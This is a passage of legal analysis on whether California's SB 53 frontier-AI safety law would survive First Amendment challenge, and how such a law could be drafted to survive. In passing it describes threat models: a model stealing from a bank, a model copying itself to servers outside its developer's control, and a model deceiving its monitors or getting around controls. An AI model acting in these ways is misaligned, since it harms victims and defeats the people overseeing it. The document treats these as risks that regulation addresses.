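The crime branch mostly covers acts. Suppose a company lets a model run its accounts unsupervised, and the model breaks into a bank's computers and steals customers' money. The theft harms the customers whether or not anyone reads anything the model wrote. The obvious safeguards are limits on which systems the model can reach and staff who can shut it down. Some of the listed crimes do require words, since extortion needs a threat and theft by false pretense needs a lie, but a company that stops its model from blackmailing people isn't suppressing an opinion.

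The escape branch is similar. A model might copy itself to a server that its developer doesn't control, and the developer would guard against this by securing its computers and checking the model's activity. The model's words could matter if it lied to the people monitoring it. Training it not to lie to them would change what it says, but that is very different from deciding what the public may read.

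In the weapons branch, the danger usually comes from what the model writes. Someone asks how to make a virus spread more easily, the model explains, and the person uses the answer. A model could also help by operating laboratory equipment. The usual safeguard is to make the model refuse such requests.

One of the three branches depends mainly on the content of a model's output. The Ninth Circuit judged the Design Code's assessment by its content items, which made up most of the list. A court that took the same approach to SB 53 would find that the law is mostly about acts.

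### Is refusing to help with a weapon censorship?

A challenger could argue that the weapons branch repeats the Design Code's mistake. To describe its safeguards for biology, a large developer will probably have to decide which questions about viruses its model may answer. Users then lose access to information that a private company, prompted by the state, has judged harmful. A filter that stops a poisoner may also stop a graduate student working on a vaccine, and a nervous company will probably block more than it needs to.

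This argument assumes that the First Amendment protects a model's answers, which no court has settled. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect text that people create with a model, but not to give the model its own speech rights. If they are right, users would have the better claim.

#### Technical help and disfavored opinions

California would first reply that the 2024 panel objected to making companies measure the risk that children would see "disfavored speech", and that instructions for a weapon don't fit that description. A method for growing anthrax expresses no position in a public debate, and people who disagree about most other AI questions don't want strangers to have it. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that labeling content harmful can raise concerns about editorial judgment over other people's speech. But a developer's filter applies to its own product's answers, whereas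 the Design Code concerned what children might see from anyone.

That reply is partly right, but technical help is still speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a federal law against giving foreign terrorist organizations "material support", which includes training and expert advice. An American human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated terrorist organization, to resolve disputes peacefully through international law.

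The government argued that the law regulated conduct, so the Court should apply only the *O'Brien* test. The justices disagreed because the group would break the law by communicating, and whether that communication was illegal depended on what the group said. They applied a more demanding standard but still upheld the law as applied to the help the group wanted to give.

A challenger can therefore cite the decision to show that a law against expert advice regulates speech by its content, even when the people receiving the advice are terrorists, while California can cite it to show that such a law may still be upheld. But the federal law covered only speech to, or coordinated with, groups the speaker knew to be terrorist organizations, and it left people free to campaign independently. A developer's biology filter, by contrast, affects every user, nearly all of whom are innocent.

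California also can't simply declare that weapons advice has no protection. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the violent video game case, the U.S. Supreme Court said a legislature may not create a new category of unprotected speech by weighing the speech's value against its social costs. The state would have to fit the advice into a category of speech that the law has long punished. Under *Giboney*, it could probably do this for instructions given to someone carrying out an attack, but it would be harder to do for the same instructions given to the graduate student.

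#### Does SB 53 decide what a model withholds?

California could also reply that SB 53 doesn't specify what developers must withhold, but in that simple form the reply fails. The Design Code didn't specify what businesses must hide from children either, and the 2024 panel thought that was part of the problem, because California was "delegating the controversial question" to the businesses.

The Design Code required a plan to mitigate or eliminate each risk before children used a service. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to "applying mitigations" but leaves open whether the model must refuse anything. The developer could instead give its most sensitive answers only to verified biologists, watch for suspicious accounts, or delay a release. But a framework has to include some mitigation, so a developer that announced its model would answer every question about nerve agents,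 with no other safeguard, might have trouble showing that it had any mitigation.

#### Information that is already public

SB 53 excludes risks from information a model gives out if the public could already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. If a textbook explains how chlorine gas damages the lungs as well as a model does, the developer can ignore the model's explanation when assessing catastrophic risk. The Design Code had no comparable exclusion for news reports or library books.

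The exclusion may protect less than it seems to. Suppose the steps for making a toxin are scattered across 40 published papers, and a model assembles them into a plan that a beginner can follow. Each fact is public, but the plan probably isn't available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A very capable model is most useful, and most dangerous, when it combines information in this way.

An answer also doesn't count as public just because another company's model gives it, so a developer may have to treat an answer as a risk even if users can get it free from a competitor. A challenger could argue that blocking the answer would restrict speech without making anyone safer, and that nobody can apply the exclusion for public information without comparing the content of the model's answers with that of books and websites.

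These objections don't make SB 53 a close copy of the Design Code. The censorship ground barely applies to the crime and escape branches, and it gives a challenger only an arguable point about weapons. That point would be much stronger if a state ordered models to refuse a list of topics. SB 53 also doesn't order anyone to keep research secret. Mark and Scher think a government that classified AI research would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, because it would be stopping speech in advance.

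### Would a large enough danger satisfy strict scrutiny?

If a court treats a developer's opinion about catastrophic risk as noncommercial speech, it may apply strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, both sides agreed that fighting terrorism was an urgent objective of the highest order. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* describes the government's interest in national security in similar terms.

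California would still need to be careful about which interest it claimed. The legislature found that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", which are sensible reasons for passing a law but less weighty than saving lives. California would have a stronger argument in the finding that incident reporting enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge.

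A compelling interest also isn't enough. Although climate change is a very large danger, the Ninth Circuit blocked the climate-risk narratives that SB 261 required because it thought California had less restrictive options. The size of a possible AI catastrophe satisfies the first part of the test, but the state would still need evidence and a law that fits the problem.

#### The proof required in the video game case

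In *Brown*, California admitted that it couldn't show a direct causal link between violent video games and harm to children. It relied on psychologists' studies, which Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, found unconvincing.

Nearly all of the research showed correlation, not causation, and the effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert testified that violent television had about the same effect and that the same effects appeared in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons.

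California argued that legislators could make a reasonable prediction from competing studies, as the Court had allowed in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994). Scalia answered that *Turner* applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. Under strict scrutiny, the state had to identify an "actual problem", and ambiguous proof was not enough because the state bore the risk of uncertainty.

This standard is hard to meet for laws about disasters that have not happened. Mark and Scher point out that governments have usually acted after a catastrophe, as when the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. They think that acting only after a catastrophe may be too late for AI. But Scalia's opinion makes no exception for dangers too large to wait for.

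In *Brown*, however, California was defending a ban on selling games, so it had to connect the speech it restricted to a harm. To defend SB 53's reporting duties, the state would instead need to connect a lack of information to a harm. It would have to show that models can do dangerous things, that outsiders often can't tell, and that a report would let someone act in time.

A court might accept outsiders' ignorance as the actual problem. A challenger would object that this reasoning would justify any disclosure law, because people always know less before a disclosure than after it. The objection is fair, so the state would be wise to show how someone would use the information.

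Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the video game law was invalid, but only because he thought its wording was too vague. He wanted courts to be more cautious about new technology, since its effects may become clear only with time and legislators may understand them better than judges. The majority replied in a footnote that a judge who isn't sure whether games differ from other media can't say that the law satisfies strict scrutiny.

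The U.S. Supreme Court has since joined Alito in calling for caution. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), it urged caution with technologies that have "transformative capabilities," but the justices were explaining why they would decide the case narrowly. That kind of caution doesn't tell a judge who should win when the evidence about a new technology is uncertain.

#### What a state could put in evidence

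California has a new source of evidence because its own law now requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Developers can include these summaries in a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a model. A developer that has described a risk in its system card would find it awkward to argue in court that the risk is imaginary.

The state could add tests by outside evaluators and reports of incidents. What they would prove differs by branch.

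| Branch | Useful evidence | What a challenger could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Scores on biology tests; trials of whether people do harmless laboratory work better with a model's help | A score measures knowledge; harmless work is a poor substitute for making a weapon; books may help almost as much |
| Autonomous crime | Hacking tests in closed networks; incidents in which models entered real systems | Closed networks may be easier targets; a break-in is far from a billion-dollar loss |
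| Escape | Tests of whether models deceive their monitors; cases of models getting around controls in ordinary use | Testers may have set a trap; getting around one control isn't a catastrophe |

For weapons, a randomized trial would address one of the main faults in the video game studies, which was that they showed correlation rather than causation. Researchers could give a model to half the volunteers, let the others use only a search engine, and compare how well they carried out a harmless laboratory task. A difference would be evidence that the model caused it, at least for that task. If the difference were slight, a challenger would cite Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), where the Court noted that the effects attributed to violent video games were small and had also been found in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons. A large difference would be much better evidence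 than California had in that case.

Incidents outside a test are the best evidence of an actual problem. If a developer reported that its model had left a test environment and broken into another company's network, California would no longer have to argue that this could happen, but the claim that a similar event could kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion would still be a prediction it had to defend. The incident would support that prediction more strongly if the model had continued despite real safeguards than if someone had left a connection open by mistake.

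SB 53 itself discounts some results of staged tests, since deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count as a critical safety incident. A challenger could cite this against the state if most of the state's evidence came from such tests. The state could reply that crash tests are also staged, and people still learn something about cars from them.

Some of the best evidence may be hard to use in public, because incident reports and summaries about internal use are confidential. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but the report can include only anonymized and aggregated information. California's lawyers might have to ask a judge to read the details in private.

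A challenger would probably begin with what legislators knew when they passed the law. They wrote in their 2025 findings that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities" that pose catastrophic risks, which sounds like the kind of worry that failed to justify the law in *Brown*. But California did some investigating first. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A state working group then wrote a report, which the findings cite. Evidence from 2026 would strengthen the state's case, though a challenger might object that no legislator had seen it.

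California may find it hardest to prove that reports reduce the danger. In the climate case, it had studies that found lower emissions under similar mandates. Nobody can measure a drop in AI catastrophes the same way, because they are so rare. California would need evidence of smaller effects, such as outside researchers finding a mistake in a published assessment or a developer adding a safeguard after an incident report.

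#### Would judges defer on national security?

The Court was much more willing to accept predictions in *Humanitarian Law Project*, which it decided a year before *Brown*. Congress had found, and the executive branch agreed, that terrorist groups are so tainted by crime that any contribution helps them commit more of it. The majority reasoned that lessons in international law could give the Kurdistan Workers' Party techniques for a broader violent strategy.

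The Court deferred to the government on these facts, though not on what the First Amendment means. It reasoned that judges lack expertise in national security and foreign affairs, that information about threats is hard to get, and that officials must often rely on informed judgment instead of concrete evidence.

*TikTok v. Garland* followed the same approach to predictions. A 2024 federal law barred companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok in the United States unless the app was separated from Chinese control. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and upheld the law. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update*, every justice except Neil Gorsuch agreed that the law was content-neutral as applied to TikTok and its users, so it faced only intermediate scrutiny.

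A critical column in the ABA Journal quotes the opinion as giving "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress". The justices accepted a forecast that China could use the app's data to track federal employees or collect material for blackmail.

The lower court's decision in that case may be more useful to a state facing strict scrutiny, because it shows that a prediction about security can sometimes satisfy that test. The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the TikTok law, finding the government's security reasons compelling and the law narrow enough.

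California would have trouble claiming the same deference. In both cases, the justices deferred to Congress and federal officials, who, unlike a state legislature, have intelligence agencies and responsibility for foreign affairs. Both laws also concerned foreign organizations or governments, while SB 53 covers a model that escapes because of an engineer's mistake in San Francisco. And the TikTok law was content-neutral, whereas SB 53 specifies what developers must write about.

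Some of the practical reasons for deference do fit AI. Judges know little about frontier models, the companies hold most of the evidence, and a wrong guess could do great harm. These reasons are strongest for the weapons branch, which is closest to traditional national security. They might lead a judge to give California's evidence more weight, but not to defer as much as the justices did to Congress. The case for deference would be considerably stronger if Congress imposed similar reporting duties. If federal officials told a court that a state's law was harming national security, deference to those officials could hurt the state.

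#### Could the state do it with less speech?

Most of the less restrictive options that the Ninth Circuit listed for the Design Code wouldn't work against catastrophic harms from frontier AI. One was teaching parents about content filters, which wouldn't stop a model from attacking a power station. Another was relying on existing criminal law, which still applies to people who misuse models. But prosecutors can't charge a model, and a conviction after a biological attack doesn't undo the harm to its victims.

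A challenger would point to alternatives to a mandate, starting with voluntary reports. In *Brown*, the game industry already had a rating system that kept many violent games from children, and Scalia wrote that filling the "remaining modest gap" could hardly be a compelling interest. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major AI developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but added that not all developers report consistently or fully enough. California would have to show that this gap is more than modest.

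The scale of the harm helps the state. The majority in *Brown* said the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress toward its goals. This makes sense for video game sales, where one more shop that checks ages makes little difference. But closing a small gap may be worth much more when a single failure can kill thousands of people. If nine large developers publish careful reports and a tenth publishes none, the tenth company's model could be the one that causes a disaster.

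The state could also test models itself. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit thought California could make its own estimates of suppliers' emissions. Officials can't use industry averages to estimate what an unreleased model will do, but a law could make developers give government testers access, which would require very little speech from the companies. A lack of staff would be a weak objection under strict scrutiny, because the state must use the least restrictive effective option even if another is cheaper.

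California could also require confidential reports, which would give emergency officials most of what they need. SB 53 already requires them for incidents and for developers' internal use of their models. To defend mandatory publication, California would have to explain how informing the public makes a catastrophe less likely. Its best argument is probably that independent scientists can spot a badly designed test that a small state office would miss.

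The law already lets developers redact the documents they must publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify the redactions where they can do so safely.

A challenger could accept all of this and still ask why the state needs a company's opinions as well as its test results. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, and to avoid requiring businesses to adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. "Catastrophic risk" could be such a framing. In its own findings, California calls for "objective" reporting, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to say whether a risk is serious. The state could answer that a score is hard to interpret without an explanation from the people who built the model. But a state with access to the full results could hire its own experts to interpret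 them.

The last problem is what SB 53 leaves out. In *Brown*, the majority was suspicious that California restricted violent games but not violent cartoons, and that it let children have the games if a parent, or even an aunt or uncle, agreed. Scalia wrote that this "is not how one addresses a serious social problem."

SB 53 requires risk summaries only from developers with large revenues, yet the legislature found that smaller companies' models may also pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. The crime branch covers only acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang closely directed a model through a cyberattack on a hospital network, the attack would seem to fall outside that branch, even if many patients died.

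California has a good explanation for the revenue limit. The limit spares small companies a burden and selects developers by their resources, not their views. Scalia worried that a law with large gaps may be aimed at speakers the state dislikes, but starting with the biggest developers doesn't suggest that motive. The gap for supervised cyberattacks is harder to explain.

Of the duties in SB 53, incident reporting would probably have the best chance of surviving strict scrutiny. Officials can't respond to an incident that nobody tells them about, and a short confidential report is about the least speech that would inform them. A requirement to publish an opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable would have the worst chance, because the state could get most of the same benefit by requiring developers to disclose the facts behind that opinion.

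## How would a challenge to an AI safety law be fought, and how could the law be written to survive it?

A developer suing to stop California from enforcing SB 53 would have to choose between a facial challenge and an as-applied challenge. In a facial challenge, the developer would ask the court to block a provision for everyone it covers, while in an as-applied challenge it would ask for protection only for itself. The choice determines what the developer has to prove and how much of the law the court could strike down.

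### What a facial challenger has to prove

In most areas of law, a facial challenger must show that a statute would be invalid in every situation or has no "plainly legitimate sweep". The Supreme Court relaxes this rule for speech because people may stay silent rather than risk a penalty. Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned Florida and Texas social media laws, a court may strike down a law if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

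The court has to work out which activities the law regulates and who carries them out. It then decides which applications of the law violate the First Amendment and weighs them against the ones that don't.

Suppose a city requires a permit for anything left on a sidewalk. Of the 100 permits it issues in a year, 90 are for scaffolding and dumpsters and 10 are for newspaper racks. If the rule is unconstitutional only for the racks, a publisher would probably lose a facial challenge but could still win a case about its own racks.

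#### Why the impact assessment was different

The Ninth Circuit noted in 2024 that nobody in the Design Code case had paid much attention to these requirements. The judges thought this did not matter for the impact assessment, because every covered business had to consider the same eight factors and plan to reduce any risks it found. They could decide whether California may impose that duty without speculating about its effect on particular companies.

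The judges couldn't do the same for most of the other provisions. The ban on dark patterns, for example, might cover endless scrolling on X, autoplay on YouTube or "streaks" on Snapchat, which reward people for using the app every day. The judges didn't know whether such features are speech. Even if some are, a ban might be content-neutral and face an easier test.

To win a facial challenge, even against a uniform duty, a challenger has to show that the duty raises a First Amendment problem across the businesses it covers and that the state would usually lose. The rule requiring privacy notices suited to users' ages always compels speech, but the panel couldn't say that a substantial majority of the notices would fail First Amendment review.

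#### The record that NetChoice didn't build

In 2026 the Ninth Circuit put the burden of assembling the facts on the challenger. NetChoice had focused on companies that publish content, but the judges also wanted evidence about a wide range of other services. Without it, they couldn't tell what share of the law's applications was unconstitutional. They acknowledged that collecting this evidence might be "unrealistic", but said NetChoice had chosen the harder kind of case.

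NetChoice could have sued on behalf of particular members instead. It did include as-applied claims in its revised complaint but gave them one sentence in its request for an injunction, and Judge Freeman rejected them. Johnson reads the decision as a warning to challengers to develop their cases fully.

A challenger can avoid this problem by arguing that the law is vague. The panel blocked the limits on data use and the ban on dark patterns without a list of everyone they affected, because it found the wording too unclear to tell any business what the law prohibited. It was especially concerned that a company might be liable for harm to a single child.

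SB 53 is less vulnerable to a vagueness argument because its numerical thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage are much clearer than a child's "well-being". A developer could still object to an incident definition that depends on "materially increased" catastrophic risk, or to New York's requirement that frameworks describe safety practices "in detail", but those phrases probably don't make the laws as a whole too vague to follow.

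### Suing over a law that covers a few companies

Much of NetChoice's case failed for lack of a record, but a challenger to SB 53 could supply one far more easily. So few companies are large frontier developers that the challenger could describe each of them, along with its models and published reports. These developers also have the same main duties. The challenger would argue that every large developer must explain how it judges catastrophic risk, just as every business under the Design Code had to give its opinion on harm to children.

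California's best answer would be about how the court should weigh a document that mixes facts and opinions. A release report might contain 30 test results and two paragraphs about what they mean. A judge who treats each report as a single application of the law could find that every application compels some opinion. The state has a better chance if the judge looks at what the reports mostly contain.

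Both sides can cite the 2024 ruling. The panel blocked the whole assessment without deciding whether two of the eight items would be valid by themselves, which helps a challenger. But it also explained that most of the items concerned harmful content, so the law's defenders can say that the panel considered what the assessment was mainly about.

SB 53 also lets one company publish numerical thresholds and scores while another relies on its managers' judgment and has to explain it. A court might find that the law compels much more opinion from some companies than from others, which would make a facial ruling harder to justify. A careful challenger would also leave smaller developers out of the case, because their reports contain only basic product details, and would attack only the provision that makes large developers summarize their risk assessments.

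#### One developer suing for itself

A developer that brings an as-applied suit doesn't have to describe anyone else's business. xAI took this approach against AB 2013, but it lost the first round, partly because its evidence was too general. A developer suing over SB 53 would do better to identify a particular statement it doesn't want to make and show that the law requires that statement.

A company challenging the law would have to explain why the legal duty adds a burden if it already publishes similar statements. If it publishes little, it might have to give the state's lawyers its internal assessments, which could become evidence that the law is needed.

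The developer would also win less. An order would normally protect only the company that sued, and a judge could narrow it further by barring California from penalizing the developer for leaving out its opinions but letting the state require the scores. But the difference between the two kinds of suit matters less when a law covers only a handful of companies, because if the Ninth Circuit ruled for one developer, the others could file nearly identical cases within days.

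In either kind of suit, California would probably fight harder over the rest of the preliminary injunction test than it did in the Design Code appeals. It could argue that the public interest weighs against blocking incident reports while a case is pending, because officials might miss a warning.

### What would be left of SB 53?

If a court struck down part of SB 53, it would have to decide whether the rest could stay. This question of severability depends on state law, even in federal court. California courts look at three things:

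- **Grammar.** The invalid part must come out without changing the wording of the other provisions.
- **Function.** The remaining provisions must work without it and be capable of enforcement.
- **Legislative intent.** Lawmakers must have been willing to pass the rest if they had known that part of the law was invalid.

A clause providing that a law's valid parts should survive creates a presumption in the state's favor. The Design Code has no such clause, but a court can keep a law's valid parts without one.

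In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked the Design Code's cure period because that provision referred to the impact assessment. The court saw no reason why an advisory group on children's data couldn't operate without the assessments.

A challenge to SB 53 would most likely target the requirement to publish frameworks and summaries of risk assessments. The law is worded so that a court could probably remove the publishing requirement and leave the other duties intact. If the court also struck down the duty to write a framework, much more of the law would be lost.

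| Part of SB 53 | If only publication of frameworks and risk summaries fell | If the duty to write a framework fell too |
|---|---|---|
| Following the framework | Probably remains | Falls |
| Confidential summaries about internal use | Remain | Remain, but a developer that makes no assessments may have nothing to send |
| Incident reports | Remain | Remain |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Remains | Remains |
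| Ban on misleading statements about following the framework | Remains | Has nothing to apply to |
| Basic product details | Remain | Remain |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Remains | Remains |

A framework that nobody outside the company sees would be harder to enforce. The Attorney General could still investigate, perhaps after an employee complained, but he would have no published promises to compare with the developer's conduct. That weakens the state's case that the framework duty can function on its own.

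A challenger would also argue that SB 53 is a transparency law, and that the legislature wouldn't have wanted a secret version of it. The Ninth Circuit cited cases in which courts refused to keep the rest of a local ordinance because what was left no longer did what the city intended. But it also quoted the California Supreme Court's more generous test of whether lawmakers would have preferred the valid part "to nothing". Incident reporting should survive that test because it is meant to help officials respond to emergencies and doesn't depend on anyone publishing a framework.

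### Has anyone challenged these laws?

No developer or trade group seems to have sued over SB 53 as of December 2026. There is also no clear sign of a suit against New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, though that is less certain. The nearest threat is still indirect: xAI's appeal over AB 2013.

A lawsuit may still come. xAI challenged AB 2013 three days before it took effect, and NetChoice also challenged the Design Code before its effective date. The New York law and much of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, so a challenger who wants to block them from the start would have reason to file around the end of 2026.

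#### The federal government

The federal government could also oppose a state AI safety law. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Attorney General must create a task force to challenge unlawful state AI laws that harm innovation. The Secretary of Commerce must publish an evaluation of state laws that conflict with national AI policy, and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have such laws.

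According to JD Supra's *Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, the Commerce Department's evaluation must look especially for laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that compel disclosures in possible violation of the First Amendment. Lawyers could easily argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act are disclosure laws of this kind, but the order names only Colorado's AI Act.

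In February 2026 two Republican members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to put the RAISE Act on its list along with the Colorado law, as S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reported. The letter, which Rep. Gabe Evans posted, describes the department's task as checking how state laws affect interstate commerce and whether they are consistent with the First Amendment. The members made their request before New York adopted the amendment that rewrote the RAISE Act.

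The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, it will challenge state laws that are illegal, unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, or conflict with existing federal regulations. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating the task force doesn't displace any state law. Congress expressly barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services when it deregulated the airlines, but it has passed no such statute for AI. The administration therefore has to persuade judges to block state laws one at a time.

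The Commerce Department was slower. Its deadline was 11 March, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) wrote in June that the department had still not published its evaluation or the notice about broadband money.

The Justice Department has supported xAI in at least two lawsuits against state AI laws, neither of which is a frontier safety law. One suit challenges Colorado's AI Act, and the other challenges Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which generates fake nude images of people. The department filed a statement of interest in the Minnesota case in August, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

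The department then created another AI group in November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The group is also the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. It is too early to say whether policing AI misuse will make the department any more receptive to state-mandated safety reports.

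A developer would be the natural plaintiff in any compelled-speech challenge to SB 53, because the right not to speak belongs to the company. The Justice Department could support the developer or bring its own claims.

#### xAI's suit against Colorado

The Colorado case followed that pattern. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers would have had to disclose how they evaluate and reduce that risk, and businesses using the systems would have had to complete annual impact assessments. A violation could cost up to $20,000.

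xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, describes two separate speech claims. xAI said the law would force it to change what its model Grok says to suit Colorado's views on contested subjects, and would also compel disclosures about how it deals with bias. It added claims that the law was vague, regulated business outside Colorado, and violated equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity.

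Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, and the court agreed. The department's complaint relied on equal protection (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026) and left the speech claims to xAI.

Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). xAI no longer faced the law, but apparently no court had ruled on whether the state could compel those disclosures. The suit may not have caused the repeal, since a working group convened by Governor Jared Polis had proposed changes three weeks before xAI sued.

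The case is therefore weak evidence about how SB 53 would do in court. Colorado wanted companies to discuss discrimination as the state defined it, and that definition took a position on diversity programs. SB 53 requires companies to discuss weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would be harder to claim that this makes a company adopt the state's politics, though a developer that thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated would certainly claim it.

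### How to draft a law that could survive

Legislators can make a law more likely to survive a challenge, but most ways of doing so make it less useful or harder to pass. How one state writes its law also affects other states. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can create a precedent that makes better ones harder to defend.

Some precautions are easy to take. SB 53 defines whom it covers by computing power and revenue, which don't depend on the content of anyone's speech. A law can also define harm by numbers instead of words like "well-being". Johnson notes that Vermont, South Carolina and Nebraska have already tightened the language of their children's laws.

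#### Ask for results before opinions

The most useful change would be to require facts and leave the company's conclusions optional. For the biology test described earlier, a law could require the company to report the score of 124, the specialists' average of 90, how the staff ran the test, and whether the model's safeguards were switched on. The company wouldn't have to say whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Sokhansanj and Arnold also advise tying disclosures to a product where possible, so that they help people evaluate the model they might use.

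If the law requires developers to report only test results, readers may misunderstand the score. The developers may know that the test was too easy, or that the model guessed well on one type of question, but they might never have to disclose this. If the law lists specific tests, it will also go out of date as models improve. A state could let an agency update the list and hire experts to interpret the results, but the agency would need enough staff to do this.

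Legislators could also make it safer for a company to volunteer an explanation. SB 53 protects a statement about catastrophic risk only if it was reasonable and made in good faith. Protecting all honest explanations of test results would encourage developers to say more, though it would also protect some careless ones.

#### Attach the report to a binding rule

A state can more easily defend a required report as part of regulating conduct if the report shows whether a company obeyed a rule. For example, a state might prohibit developers from releasing a model that scores above 110 unless they have installed certain safeguards, and then require them to report the score and provide a record of the safeguards. Most of the report would then show whether the developer had followed the rule.

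But someone has to choose the number, and setting it too low would delay useful models, while setting it too high would give false comfort. A binding limit is also much harder to enact, as the veto of SB 1047 showed. A state could begin with rules that require less prediction, such as a duty to secure model weights against theft, and require developers to keep records of their compliance. These rules would protect against fewer dangers, but the legal argument for them would be strong.

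The Design Code lost its cure period because legislators had tied it to the assessment. To avoid a similar result, a safety law should put its limits on conduct in their own section, with penalties that still apply if a court blocks every reporting requirement. The reports should still clearly relate in substance to those limits.

#### Let developers use their own terms

SB 53 already lets developers describe their safety practices in their own words, which helps distinguish it from laws that impose the government's categories, but this also makes the documents hard to compare. One company may call a risk "high" when another would call it "moderate", and a hospital choosing between their models can't tell whether the risks actually differ.

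A law could require every developer to use a few standard measurements and leave the rest of the framework to each company. Neutral measurements, such as the number of questions and the percentage of dangerous requests that got through, don't make a company endorse anything. Requiring a scale from "safe" to "catastrophic" would be much riskier legally.

#### Choose who receives the report

The 2024 panel recognized that confidentiality can make a reporting duty less burdensome but also less useful to the public. Legislators can avoid much of this tradeoff by deciding whether each report should be confidential based on its purpose. Incident reports are mainly for officials who have to respond, so they lose little value if kept confidential. But confidentiality would defeat the purpose of a report meant to let independent scientists check a developer's tests.

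Sending everything to an agency would also make it harder for the state to defend the reports as commercial speech. As a compromise, developers could file technical results with the agency, which would remove sensitive details and publish the rest. Developers would still have to speak to the state, but they wouldn't have to present the information to the public as their own message.

#### Use auditors carefully

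An independent auditor can make judgments so that the developer doesn't have to state them, but Illinois loses some of this advantage by requiring the developer to publish the auditor's findings. If the state published them instead, the developer would only have to hire the auditor, open its records and answer questions.

Audits cost money, and few people have both the technical skill to examine a frontier model and no financial ties to the company that built it. If the law requires the auditor to check only whether the company followed its own framework, a developer with weak promises can pass every year. The audit would be more useful if the auditor also judged whether the promises are adequate, but legislators would then have to decide what happens when the auditor finds they aren't. If the company must fix the problem before releasing the model, the state is back to writing a binding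 safety standard.
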